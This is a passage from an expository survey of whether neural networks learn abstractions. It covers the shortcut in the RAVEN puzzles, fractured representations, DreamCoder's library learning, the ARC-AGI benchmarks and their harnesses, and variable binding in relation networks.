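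One reason for doubt is that a network can perform well without learning the intended concept. Mitchell told VentureBeat that she and her colleagues had tested a network that sorted photos by whether they contained an animal. It had learned to detect the blurry backgrounds that resulted when photographers focused on the animals.

### The shortcut in the RAVEN puzzles

The same thing happened with a test designed to measure abstraction. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, shapes change according to some rule along the rows and columns of a 3 × 3 grid. The last square is empty, and the test-taker picks the missing picture from eight candidates.

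Deep learning needs far more puzzles than the 60 in a standard test, so researchers wrote programs to generate them. Barrett and colleagues produced a collection with 1.2 million training puzzles, and their best network solved 63% of the test puzzles, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these puzzles were too similar and built a more varied collection of 70,000, called RAVEN. Barrett and colleagues' network solved only 15% of the RAVEN test puzzles. The best network in the comparison solved 60%, and college students solved about 84%.

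Hu and colleagues then found a flaw in RAVEN, as Mitchell recounts. The program made each of the seven wrong answers by changing one attribute of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is a large black pentagon, and three wrong answers change the shape, two the colour and two the size. Five of the eight candidates are then pentagons, six are black and six are large. Someone can find the correct answer without seeing the grid by choosing the most common value of each attribute.

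Hu and colleagues trained a standard image network on the eight answers alone, and it picked the correct one about 90% of the time. Other successful networks could also see the grid, so they may not all have used the shortcut. But when Hu and colleagues generated the wrong answers in a more balanced way, some methods that had scored well on RAVEN did much worse.

Mitchell's other objection would apply even to a flawless collection. The matrices measure general ability in people because people don't practise on thousands of them first. A network that does practise, and can then do nothing else, has not shown general ability.

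High scores from symbolic programs need the same scrutiny. A program by Lovett and colleagues solved 56 of the 60 standard matrices by matching logical descriptions of the squares, but it had not learned the abstractions it applied. People had separated the pictures into objects for it and supplied the list of attributes, relations and possible changes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

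A better test exposed RAVEN's flaw, but Kumar and colleagues are concerned with a problem that no test of inputs and outputs could reveal. They start with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary program called NEAT produced the next generation. Each image came from its own small network, which took a pixel's position and output its colour.

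One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent to produce the same picture, which it did almost perfectly. Because every unit in these networks has one value per pixel, they could also display each unit's activity as a picture.

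The two networks had very different internal structures. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network was an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer. When the researchers varied one weight at a time, the evolved network produced changes such as an opening mouth or a winking eye, while the trained network produced meaningless distortions of the skull.

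Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others. Two ways of computing the absolute value of a number show what fracture means:

y = w|x|

y = w₁ max(0, x) + w₂ max(0, −x)

If all the weights are 1, the two formulas agree for every x, but changing a weight affects their graphs differently. Setting w to 2 makes both halves of the first graph steeper, so it stays symmetric, whereas setting w₁ to 2 makes only the right half of the second graph steeper. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the general point that two representations can be equivalent for all observed data and still imply different effects of an intervention. This matters for learning because training changes the weights. A network with a single representation of symmetry could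 learn a new face by adjusting one half, while a network with a fractured representation would have to learn both halves.

The researchers found the same contrast for two other pictures and in networks made only of ReLU units. They also checked that the disorder didn't appear only because they had looked at single units instead of combinations. The comparison doesn't show that gradient descent caused the disorder, because Picbreeder's networks also started small and grew, and people chose among the results without a fixed target. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used the same evolutionary method with finished Picbreeder images as targets, and the networks came out larger and more complicated than the originals. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

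Another limitation is that the network was trained to draw only one skull, so its data never showed a jaw moving or a second face with the same symmetry. Kumar and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. They think the network might switch to a unified representation, perhaps through grokking, or might only become more fractured.

Kumar and colleagues have much weaker evidence about large models, and they present fracture in these models only as a hypothesis. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These failures suggest that the models used separate procedures for what should be the same task, but a few prompts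 can't show what happens inside a model. GPT-4's success could have come from a unified procedure for adding or from more examples involving animals.

### How DreamCoder builds a library

Program induction is a more direct way to learn program-centric abstractions. A system represents a concept as a program and searches for a program that fits the examples. It can only learn concepts that its vocabulary can express. Mitchell describes a system by Depeweg and colleagues for Bongard problems, in which the solver must say what distinguishes six pictures on the left from six on the right. People chose the shapes, properties and relations it could refer to, and these could express only 39 of the 100 original problems. The system solved 35 of those 39.

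Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that extends its own vocabulary. It starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks, each with a handful of examples, and repeats a cycle:

1. It searches for a program that solves each task. A neural network looks at the examples and estimates which operations are likely to help, and the search tries the most probable programs first.
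2. It rewrites the successful programs in equivalent forms and looks for fragments that several of them share.
3. It adds the most useful fragments to its library as new operations.
4. It combines library operations at random to create practice problems, solves these, and trains the network on them along with the real tasks. The network then guides the next search.

The system judges how useful a fragment is by how much naming it shortens the total code. If ten programs each contain the same six-token fragment, writing it out every time takes 60 tokens. Naming it takes 16, six for the definition and one for each of the ten calls. In general, a fragment of k tokens that occurs n times takes nk tokens written out and k + n tokens as a named routine, so naming it saves space if (n − 1)(k − 1) > 1. Naming a fragment that occurs only once never saves space, however long the fragment is. DreamCoder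 measures length in terms of probabilities instead of counting tokens, but it makes the same trade-off between the size of the library and the size of the programs.

The common fragment is often hidden. In one example, the system had written one program to double every number in a list and another to subtract 1 from every number. These programs could be rewritten in about 10¹⁴ ways, and Ellis and colleagues devised a compact data structure to search the rewrites without listing them all. The search found a shared routine, which programmers call "map", that applies any function to every item in a list.

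Map is a learned abstraction by the definition at the start of this section. It keeps the steps for going through the list and drops what happens to each item, leaving an open slot, f, that each new task can fill differently. Computer scientists would also call map a procedural abstraction. *Comparing the costs of abstraction for DL frameworks* (2020) illustrates this term with a routine for squaring numbers, where any procedure that computes the square is equally good.

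DreamCoder selects its routines by compression, but the evidence that they are abstractions comes from its performance on new tasks. Ellis and colleagues compared DreamCoder with versions that stored whole solutions, and DreamCoder solved more of the tasks it had not trained on. It learned to solve nearly all of the drawing and tower-building tasks, while none of the alternatives solved more than 60%.

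DreamCoder also builds new library routines from earlier ones. In the list tasks, it first learned to filter a list, then used that routine to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program makes five calls to library routines, and the system found it in under 10 minutes. Written with only the original operations, the same program takes 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it.

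Shortening the programs greatly reduces the number to search, as a rough calculation shows. With 20 possible operations at each step, there are 20³² programs of 32 steps, or about 4 × 10⁴¹, but only 3.2 million programs of five steps. Adding 20 library routines to those operations raises the five-step count to 40⁵, or about 102 million, which is still manageable. The neural network reduces the search further by ruling out most of the choices at each step.

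In another test, the system received numerical data from 60 physical laws and mathematical identities and learned 93% of them. It created a routine for inverse-square laws and used it for both gravity and the force between electric charges. Masses and charges are different, but the two laws share a program, which is the kind of similarity that Chollet says gradient-trained networks miss.

### The limits of library learning

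DreamCoder is a hybrid by design, in which a symbolic search writes and checks programs and a neural network guides the search. Performance fell when its designers removed either the network or the growing library. Its success supports the view that deep learning benefits from another component, but doesn't show that a network couldn't learn similar routines on its own.

The search takes a lot of computation. In one experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave the system only recursion and a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks and rediscovered map and other standard routines, but this took about five days on 64 processors, or almost a year of processor time.

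In most of the other experiments, people gave the system more to start with. The list tasks began with the map function, the drawing tasks with a pen and operations on angles and distances, and the tower tasks with a simulated hand. Ellis and colleagues argue that children also start with some built-in knowledge and that learning everything from scratch is unlikely to be the best route to AI. They also acknowledge that their tasks have neat symbolic solutions, whereas much real data is noisy, and that common sense and natural language would require much more innovation.

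Later researchers used language models to reduce the search. In 2023, Gabriel Grand and colleagues introduced LILO, in which a language model proposes programs and a symbolic algorithm extracts their common fragments as new routines. The language model then names and describes each routine. LILO solved more tasks than DreamCoder in string editing, reasoning about scenes and drawing, and the descriptions helped the language model use the routines correctly.

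Some systems with a library don't benefit from it in this way. In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems that use language models to build libraries for mathematics. Papers on both had reported better accuracy, but the systems hardly ever reused their stored routines. Further experiments suggested that most of the gain came from correcting errors and comparing several answers. It is also harder to tell what these systems learned for themselves. DreamCoder had to discover `map` from a few basic operations, while a language model has already processed a lot of human code that uses it.

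## The ARC puzzles as a test of abstraction

Networks tested on RAVEN could train on thousands of similar puzzles and then pick an answer from a list. But in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, every puzzle has its own rule and the solver has to draw the answer. For about five years ARC was some of the sceptics' best evidence, because language models failed at puzzles that most people find easy. By the end of 2026 the best models solved nearly all of them, and the debate was now about what their success means.

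### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet argues that skill at a task says little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data or more built-in knowledge. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn draughts. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. Without its finer details, his formula is:

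intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the useful information a system has before it starts the task, and experience is the useful information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the training cases don't determine. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same game, and both have priors of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other 1.8, the first counts as four times as intelligent on that game, because the measure divides by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.5 for the first system and 2 for the second.

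Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the length of the shortest program for a task, and no general procedure can find that program. He designed ARC to avoid this problem by keeping priors and experience small for every solver. The puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, small numbers, simple geometry and the idea that things can pursue goals. They involve no words or facts about the world, and each comes with only about three worked examples.

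### A puzzle step by step

One of the original training puzzles shows pairs of coloured grids. This is one pair, with 2 for a red cell and a dot for a blank one:

```
Input      Output

. . .      . . .  . . .  . . .
. . 2      . . .  . . .  . . .
2 . 2      . . .  . . .  . . .

           . . .  . . .  . . .
           . . .  . . .  . . 2
           . . .  . . .  2 . 2

           . . .  . . .  . . .
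           . . 2  . . .  . . 2
           2 . 2  . . .  2 . 2
```

The output is three times as wide and as high as the input, which suggests dividing the output into nine blocks. Each block is either blank or a copy of the input. The copies are in the middle right, bottom left and bottom right, exactly where the input has red cells. The input is therefore both the picture to copy and the map of where the copies go.

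The test grid has six coloured cells in an arrangement that none of the examples use. The correct answer contains six copies of this arrangement, 36 coloured cells in total, and the solver must get all 81 cells right within two attempts. Looking for the most similar example does not help much, because the answer resembles the examples only in the rule that produces it. Chollet thinks deep learning handles this program-centric kind of analogy badly.

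ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, keeps the format, but its puzzles often combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet runs with Mike Knoop, maintains the puzzles and holds yearly competitions. It publishes some puzzles, keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models, and reserves a fully private set for competition entries that run without internet access.

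### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small video games. The player gets a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told what the objects are, how the rules work or what the goal is (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to try things out, work out what counts as winning, and then plan.

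The score compares the number of actions the AI takes on a level with a baseline from people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI on how many actions it needs compared with a person. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI earns 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If it needs twice as many actions as the person, it earns 25%. A total of 30% could therefore mean that a model won every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as a person, or that it needed no more actions than a person on 30% of the levels and failed the rest. People can solve all the games, but a model with a low score may also have solved many of them.

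Chollet explained in an online discussion, copied by qiksolve, that he wanted to discount brute force and reward harder levels more than introductory ones. Brute force had already been a problem in the preview of the games. According to the notes to an interview on Podbean, Dries Smit of Tufa Labs won that round with a program that searched among the actions that changed the screen, but its performance collapsed once the organisers scored efficiency.

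### How the scores rose

The earliest successful ARC programs were symbolic. The winner of a 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. GPT-4o, answering directly, solved about 5% in 2024. By December of that year, the record for competition entries had risen from 33% to 55.5%. ARC Prize (2024) called the fact that its prize was still unclaimed "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Going by the dates on its *Blog*, ARC Prize announced two weeks later that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

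The table follows the two sets of static puzzles. Most of the 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | System | Set-up | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Program search | about 20% | – |
| Dec 2024 | Best competition entry | Limited computing power | 55.5% | – |
| Dec 2024 | o3 (preview) | Long chain of thought | 75.7–87.5% | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | Chain of thought | – | about 3% |
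| Dec 2025 | NVARC | Competition entry | – | 24.0% |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq | Refinement software around a language model | – | 54% |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Model tested by ARC Prize | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Model tested by ARC Prize | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| Dec 2026 | Fields Model | Competition entry | – | 91.25% |

The competition results are harder to attribute to high spending. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a spending limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% within the limits for 2026, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed it. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, solved almost four times the share of puzzles that the previous year's winner had solved.

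The gains came largely from what systems do after training. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) identify the "refinement loop" as the main theme of 2025. A system proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against that puzzle's examples, and uses the errors to improve it. The check is easy because a candidate rule that cannot reproduce the examples must be wrong. Poetiq's system, which works this way, scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, the first verified score above 50%, according to IntuitionLabs.

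The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Chollet sees the results as evidence for test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its behaviour while working on a new problem. This supports his old claim that enlarging bare networks would not solve ARC. It gives much less support to the claim that deep learning needs a separate symbolic component, because o3 is a neural network that learned through gradient descent to adapt by writing text.

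### How much belongs to the harness

A model's score on the interactive games depends heavily on its harness, the software that controls what information the model receives and retains. ARC Prize uses two harnesses, a standard one and a provider adapter. Greg Kamradt explains in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

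| Date | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2026 | Best model at launch | under 1% | – |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Dec 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Dec 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Dec 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

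The last three rows use the dates of the competition announcement, and their standard-harness scores come from Faisal's news report. ARC Prize's list confirms the higher scores but combines both harnesses in a single ARC-AGI-3 column. That column overstates the trend because it goes from 7.78% on the standard harness in July to 99.95% with an adapter in September. The rise on the standard harness alone is still very steep. In July, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the curve continued, the games would no longer be a useful test by the end of the year. This turned out to be right for the adapter but not for the standard harness.

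The dispute began with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reasoning the official test discarded after every action, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch each time. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet responded that companies may not use harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

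That seems a sensible boundary. A person playing a game remembers their reasoning between moves, and the adapter only stores and condenses the model's own working, without adding knowledge about the games. A score of 99.9% is therefore good evidence of what a network can do with working text and a memory for it. But it is unsuitable for comparing GPT-6 Astra with older models that ARC Prize tested without such a memory.

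Memory seems to account for much of the model's performance. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". On the standard harness, raising the effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. A likely explanation is that a model that can keep its earlier conclusions has less to work out at each step. More reasoning also cut the cost of the standard runs from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer actions.

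Schema, a harness built by Zeng and colleagues, does more than preserve memory. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. They report 98.98% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had measured at 13.33% on the same set. ARC Prize has not verified the Schema scores, and Zeng's team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better result. The gain is still far too large for the reruns to explain all of it. Because people decided that the model should work through an explicit program, Schema is closer to an engineered hybrid than the adapter is.

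A custom harness can also fit particular games too closely. The Decoder's report on the launch describes one that scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

GPT-6 Astra did something similar to Schema without a harness that prescribed it. Kamradt reports that it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation and plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A trained network thus produced explicit rules in its own notes, although sceptics have often said that such rules must come from a component outside the network. Those notes cannot establish whether the network's internal processing is also rule-like.

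### Practice on the genre

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions taken inside the game. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look efficient even though it had large priors for the task. Melanie Mitchell raised the same objection about networks trained on Raven's matrices. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but it does not stop a company from generating similar games for training.

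There is direct evidence that models have seen the static puzzles in training. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and *ARC Prize 2025 Refinement Loops Drive AI Reasoning Progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis, reports that models named the correct colours without being told the code. They had presumably learned it from ARC material in their training data. Poetiq also observed that many language models did noticeably worse on semi-private puzzles than on public ones, which suggests that the public puzzles had leaked into training. Chollet and colleagues conclude that how well reasoning models perform still depends on whether their training covered the relevant knowledge.

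None of this shows how much of the rise came from practice. Knowing the colour code does not reveal the rule of a new puzzle, and people who play the games have usually played other video games. A more informative check is whether ability on one kind of ARC task carries over to another, and the results for autumn 2026 are very uneven:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
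| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same on the static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but differ by 70 points on the games. Different harnesses may account for some of the gap, and the games also test exploration and long-term memory. But if a high ARC-AGI-2 score measured a general ability to learn new things, it should predict scores on the games better than it does. ARC-AGI-2 may instead measure an ability that different companies developed in their models by different methods, some of them narrow.

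### Correct grids and unintended rules

A model can also produce the right grid for the wrong reason. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell designed ConceptARC in 2023 to make this easier to detect. They grouped simple puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and varied each concept in many ways. A solver that understands "inside" should solve all the variations, while one that relies on a coincidence in a particular puzzle should solve only a few. People solved about 91% of the test grids, and GPT-4 solved about a third in a later experiment.

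In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave ConceptARC to o3 and other reasoning models, and asked each model for the rule as well as the output grid. They judged whether each rule was wrong, correct and intended, or correct but reliant on an unintended feature. For example, if the intended rule is to keep the largest object, and that object happens to have the colour with the highest code number in every example, a model can get those examples right with a rule about code numbers that ignores size.

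When the models received the puzzles as text, the best of them were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on such shortcuts considerably more often than people's did. With images, the models got many more grids wrong, yet a substantial share of their rules captured the intended concept. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

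Checking a model's stated rule tests abstraction better than a score alone, but the rule is only indirect evidence. A model may produce the grid by one process and describe another, and people also find it hard to explain their own reasoning. The models tested date from 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 scores rose above 90%. Repeating the experiment on models from late 2026 would help to settle whether they solve more puzzles because they recognise more of the intended concepts or because they have better shortcuts.

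### Small networks trained from scratch

Large language models bring extensive prior knowledge to ARC, so some researchers have tried networks that start with none. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won the 2025 ARC Prize paper award, uses a network with 7 million weights, compared with hundreds of billions in a large language model. The network keeps a draft of the answer and a separate set of working values. It updates the working values several times, uses them to revise the draft, then repeats the cycle with the same weights. It solved about 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

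Recursion may matter less than this design suggests. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an ordinary small transformer that reached almost the same score after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. It trains on the worked examples of the evaluation puzzles as well as the training puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and learns a separate vector for each puzzle. The weights can then encode what the puzzles have in common, while each vector specifies the rule of one puzzle. In August 2025, ARC Prize had similarly concluded that an earlier recursive network's unusual architecture added little, while repeated refinement of the answer added much more.

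Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. By comparison, a purely symbolic solver scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

These results are evidence against the idea that gradient descent always needs vast amounts of data to find a rule. However, the networks need less data partly because researchers supply some of the knowledge. They typically add copies of the puzzles that are rotated, reflected or have their colours swapped, so that the network learns that a rule should still hold after these changes. The results also make ARC-AGI-1 look weaker as a test of general intelligence, because a network that can do nothing except ARC puzzles solves nearly half of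 them.

### The invention gap

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. The improvement came within six months. ARC Prize then said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and Knoop said there was not enough evidence to call it that. Both statements are compatible with Chollet's, since a system can make real progress towards AGI and still fall well short of it. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a few hundred puzzles and games test only a small part of that ability.

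Critics can reasonably complain that the foundation releases a harder test whenever models pass the last one. The foundation answers that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so each version should target what AI still can't do. This aim is coherent, but it means that failing the newest version cannot show that deep learning has a fixed limit. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both seemed to mark such a limit for a time.

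ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, targets what the organisers call the invention gap, which Faisal describes as the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In the earlier versions, a person had already devised the rule, and the solver had to recover it from familiar notions such as symmetry or counting. Vakde observes that every concept needed for the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A test of invention would have to require a concept the solver does not yet have. It would also need a human baseline and a way to score answers its designers had not thought of. The baseline may be harder to set because ordinary people can solve ARC puzzles in minutes but seldom invent a new concept on demand.

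## Relations and the binding of variables

Many ARC rules depend on relations between objects, such as which one is largest or which two match. A feature, such as an apple's redness, belongs to a single item. A relation, such as "same as" or "left of", holds between two or more items, and its meaning does not depend on which items they are. Some critics of deep learning say that networks handle features well but relations badly, because they cannot reliably track which item has which role.

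*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates relations with a pair of scales. In one weighing a circle outweighs a square, and in another a star outweighs the circle. Anyone who sees both can infer that the star outweighs the square, because "heavier than" is transitive. They can also infer from the first weighing alone that the square does not outweigh the circle.

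### Who is chasing whom

"The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same two animals and the same relation, and differ only in which animal has which role. A network that represents a sentence by adding up its word vectors gets the same total for both, so the total does not show which animal is chasing the other. The same thing happens with pictures. If some units respond to colours and others to shapes, a red apple next to a green pear activates the same units as a green apple next to a red pear.

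The binding problem is how to keep such combinations apart. Variable binding solves it by temporarily attaching an item to a role, so that a rule written in terms of roles applies to any item that fills them.

A network can avoid the confusion by having separate units for "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased", but then what it learns about dogs that chase does not carry over to dogs that are chased. Greff and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for an ordinary network without attention. Sharing units between objects mixes up the objects' features, but giving each object its own units leaves the network with no common format for comparing them.

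### Binding by multiplication

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky worked out a general solution in the late 1980s. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990), every role and every item that fills one has its own vector. To bind an item to a role, the network multiplies each number in the role's vector by each number in the item's vector, which gives a grid of products. It then adds the grids for all the role-item pairs.

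For example, let dog = (1, 2) and cat = (3, 1), and let the roles be chaser = (1, 1) and chased = (1, −1). Multiplying dog by the chaser role gives the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), and multiplying cat by the chased role gives (3, 1) and (−3, −1). The sum is the grid on the left, and swapping the animals gives the grid on the right:

```
The dog chases the cat      The cat chases the dog

      4    3                      4    3
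     −2    1                      2   −1
```

The two grids differ, and either animal can be recovered from each. Half the sum of a grid's two rows gives the chaser, which is (1, 2), or dog, in the left grid and (3, 1), or cat, in the right. Half the difference gives the animal being chased. The same steps work for any item, including one new to the network, because they depend only on the roles.

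Exact recovery requires that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. It is therefore possible for at most as many roles as there are numbers in a role vector. With more roles, each recovered item contains traces of the others. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, says that the representation "saturates gracefully", deteriorating gradually as structures get larger.

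Binding words to roles by multiplying their vectors produces a larger representation with each level of nesting. In "Bob knows that Mary loves John", the whole of "Mary loves John" fills a role. If role vectors have 10 numbers and word vectors have 100, a simple sentence takes up 1,000 numbers, and binding that sentence to a role in a larger one takes 10,000. Later versions of this method replace the multiplication with other operations.

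Smolensky's method shows that a network can bind variables in principle. Like the universal approximation theorem, though, it shows only that a suitable arrangement exists. Smolensky specified the operations by hand, and his method does not show whether gradient descent would find equivalent ones.

### Why training might not produce binding

Greff and colleagues suspected that it usually would not. In a typical network, they argue, the architecture and the weights largely determine where information goes, and both are fixed once training ends. Binding has to change from one sentence or scene to the next. They divide the task into three parts:

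- Segregation means dividing raw input, such as an image, into separate objects.
- Representation means keeping the information about each object apart while using the same format for all of them.
- Composition means combining objects and relations into new structures as the situation requires.

Their evidence was that networks in 2020 kept failing on tasks that require all this. For example, programs that had learned the video game Breakout did badly when someone moved the paddle slightly or added a wall.

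They preferred to build suitable inductive biases into the network, such as separate slots for different objects, rather than add a symbolic component. They argued that a hybrid of network and symbolic parts needs more engineering for each task and has a rigid boundary between those parts, whereas a network can adjust all its levels together. They also pointed out that the brain behaves like a symbol manipulator without containing explicit symbols.

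This diagnosis applies only partly to transformers, because self-attention can route information differently for each input. Each token also keeps its own vector, which gives the network something like a set of slots. These two features make binding possible, but whether training produces it is an empirical question.

### One function for every pair

Relation networks build the comparison of objects into the design. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues introduced them in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (2017). If o₁ to oₙ are the vectors for n objects, the network computes

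output = f(Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ))

Here g is a small network that takes a pair of objects, the sum runs over all pairs, and f is a second network that turns the total into an answer. g uses the same weights for every pair, so what it learns about one pair applies to all of them, much as shared weights let the copying network handle the last digit. With n objects there are n² ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself.

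Santoro and colleagues tested the design on CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A typical question asks whether any other object is the same size as a particular cylinder. An image network first reduced each picture to an 8 × 8 grid of vectors, and the relation network treated each of the 64 cells as an object, which gives 4,096 pairs. The function g also received the question, so that it could compute the relation relevant to that question.

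| | All questions | Comparing attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network | 68.5% | 52.3% |
| Same design, retrained by Santoro and colleagues | 76.6% | 75.4% |
| Relation network | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| People | 92.6% | 96.0% |

The second column covers questions about whether two objects have the same colour, shape, size or material. The best earlier network was barely better than chance on these, while the relation network did slightly better than people. This result is good evidence that a small change in design can fix a relational weakness without a symbolic component. However, the pictures contain only a few kinds of object, and the network trained on hundreds of thousands of questions about them.

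Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues placed such designs in a common framework in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018). A graph network has a vector for each object and for each link between objects. In each round, it does the following:

1. It updates every link, using the two objects at its ends.
2. It combines the links that lead to each object, for example by adding them.
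3. It updates each object with the result.
4. It updates a vector that summarizes the whole graph.

A relation network is a special case in which every object is linked to every other. A sparser graph needs fewer calculations, but information travels only one link per round. If the links are the two weighings in the earlier example, a graph network needs two rounds to carry information from the star to the square.

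Self-attention is another special case. It also compares every pair, but each comparison yields a single number, the attention share aᵢⱼ, while the function g in a relation network can produce a vector that depends on both objects. A transformer compensates for its simpler comparison by using many layers, each with many attention heads, which are copies of the operation with different weights.

Even a network with the right objects and links must learn how several relations combine, and its data may not determine this. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a general version of this point and illustrate it with traffic. Suppose at most one signal controls each car in the training scenes. Then the rule that a car brakes if at least one of its signals shows "walk" fits the data as well as the rule that it brakes if an odd number do. In a new scene, two signals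 control one car and both show "walk". If drivers act contrary to the rule 20% of the time, and no pedestrian is crossing, the first rule gives a braking probability of 0.8 and the second gives 0.2.

More training scenes of the same kind would not help. The theorem is about what the data determine, so it applies equally to neural networks, symbolic programs and people. A learner needs a further assumption, which the designers of a graph network supply when they decide how it combines links. Ejaz and Bareinboim state their assumptions as a graph of causes and build them into a neural network, which did better on simulated traffic than networks without relational structure.

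### Letting only the relations through

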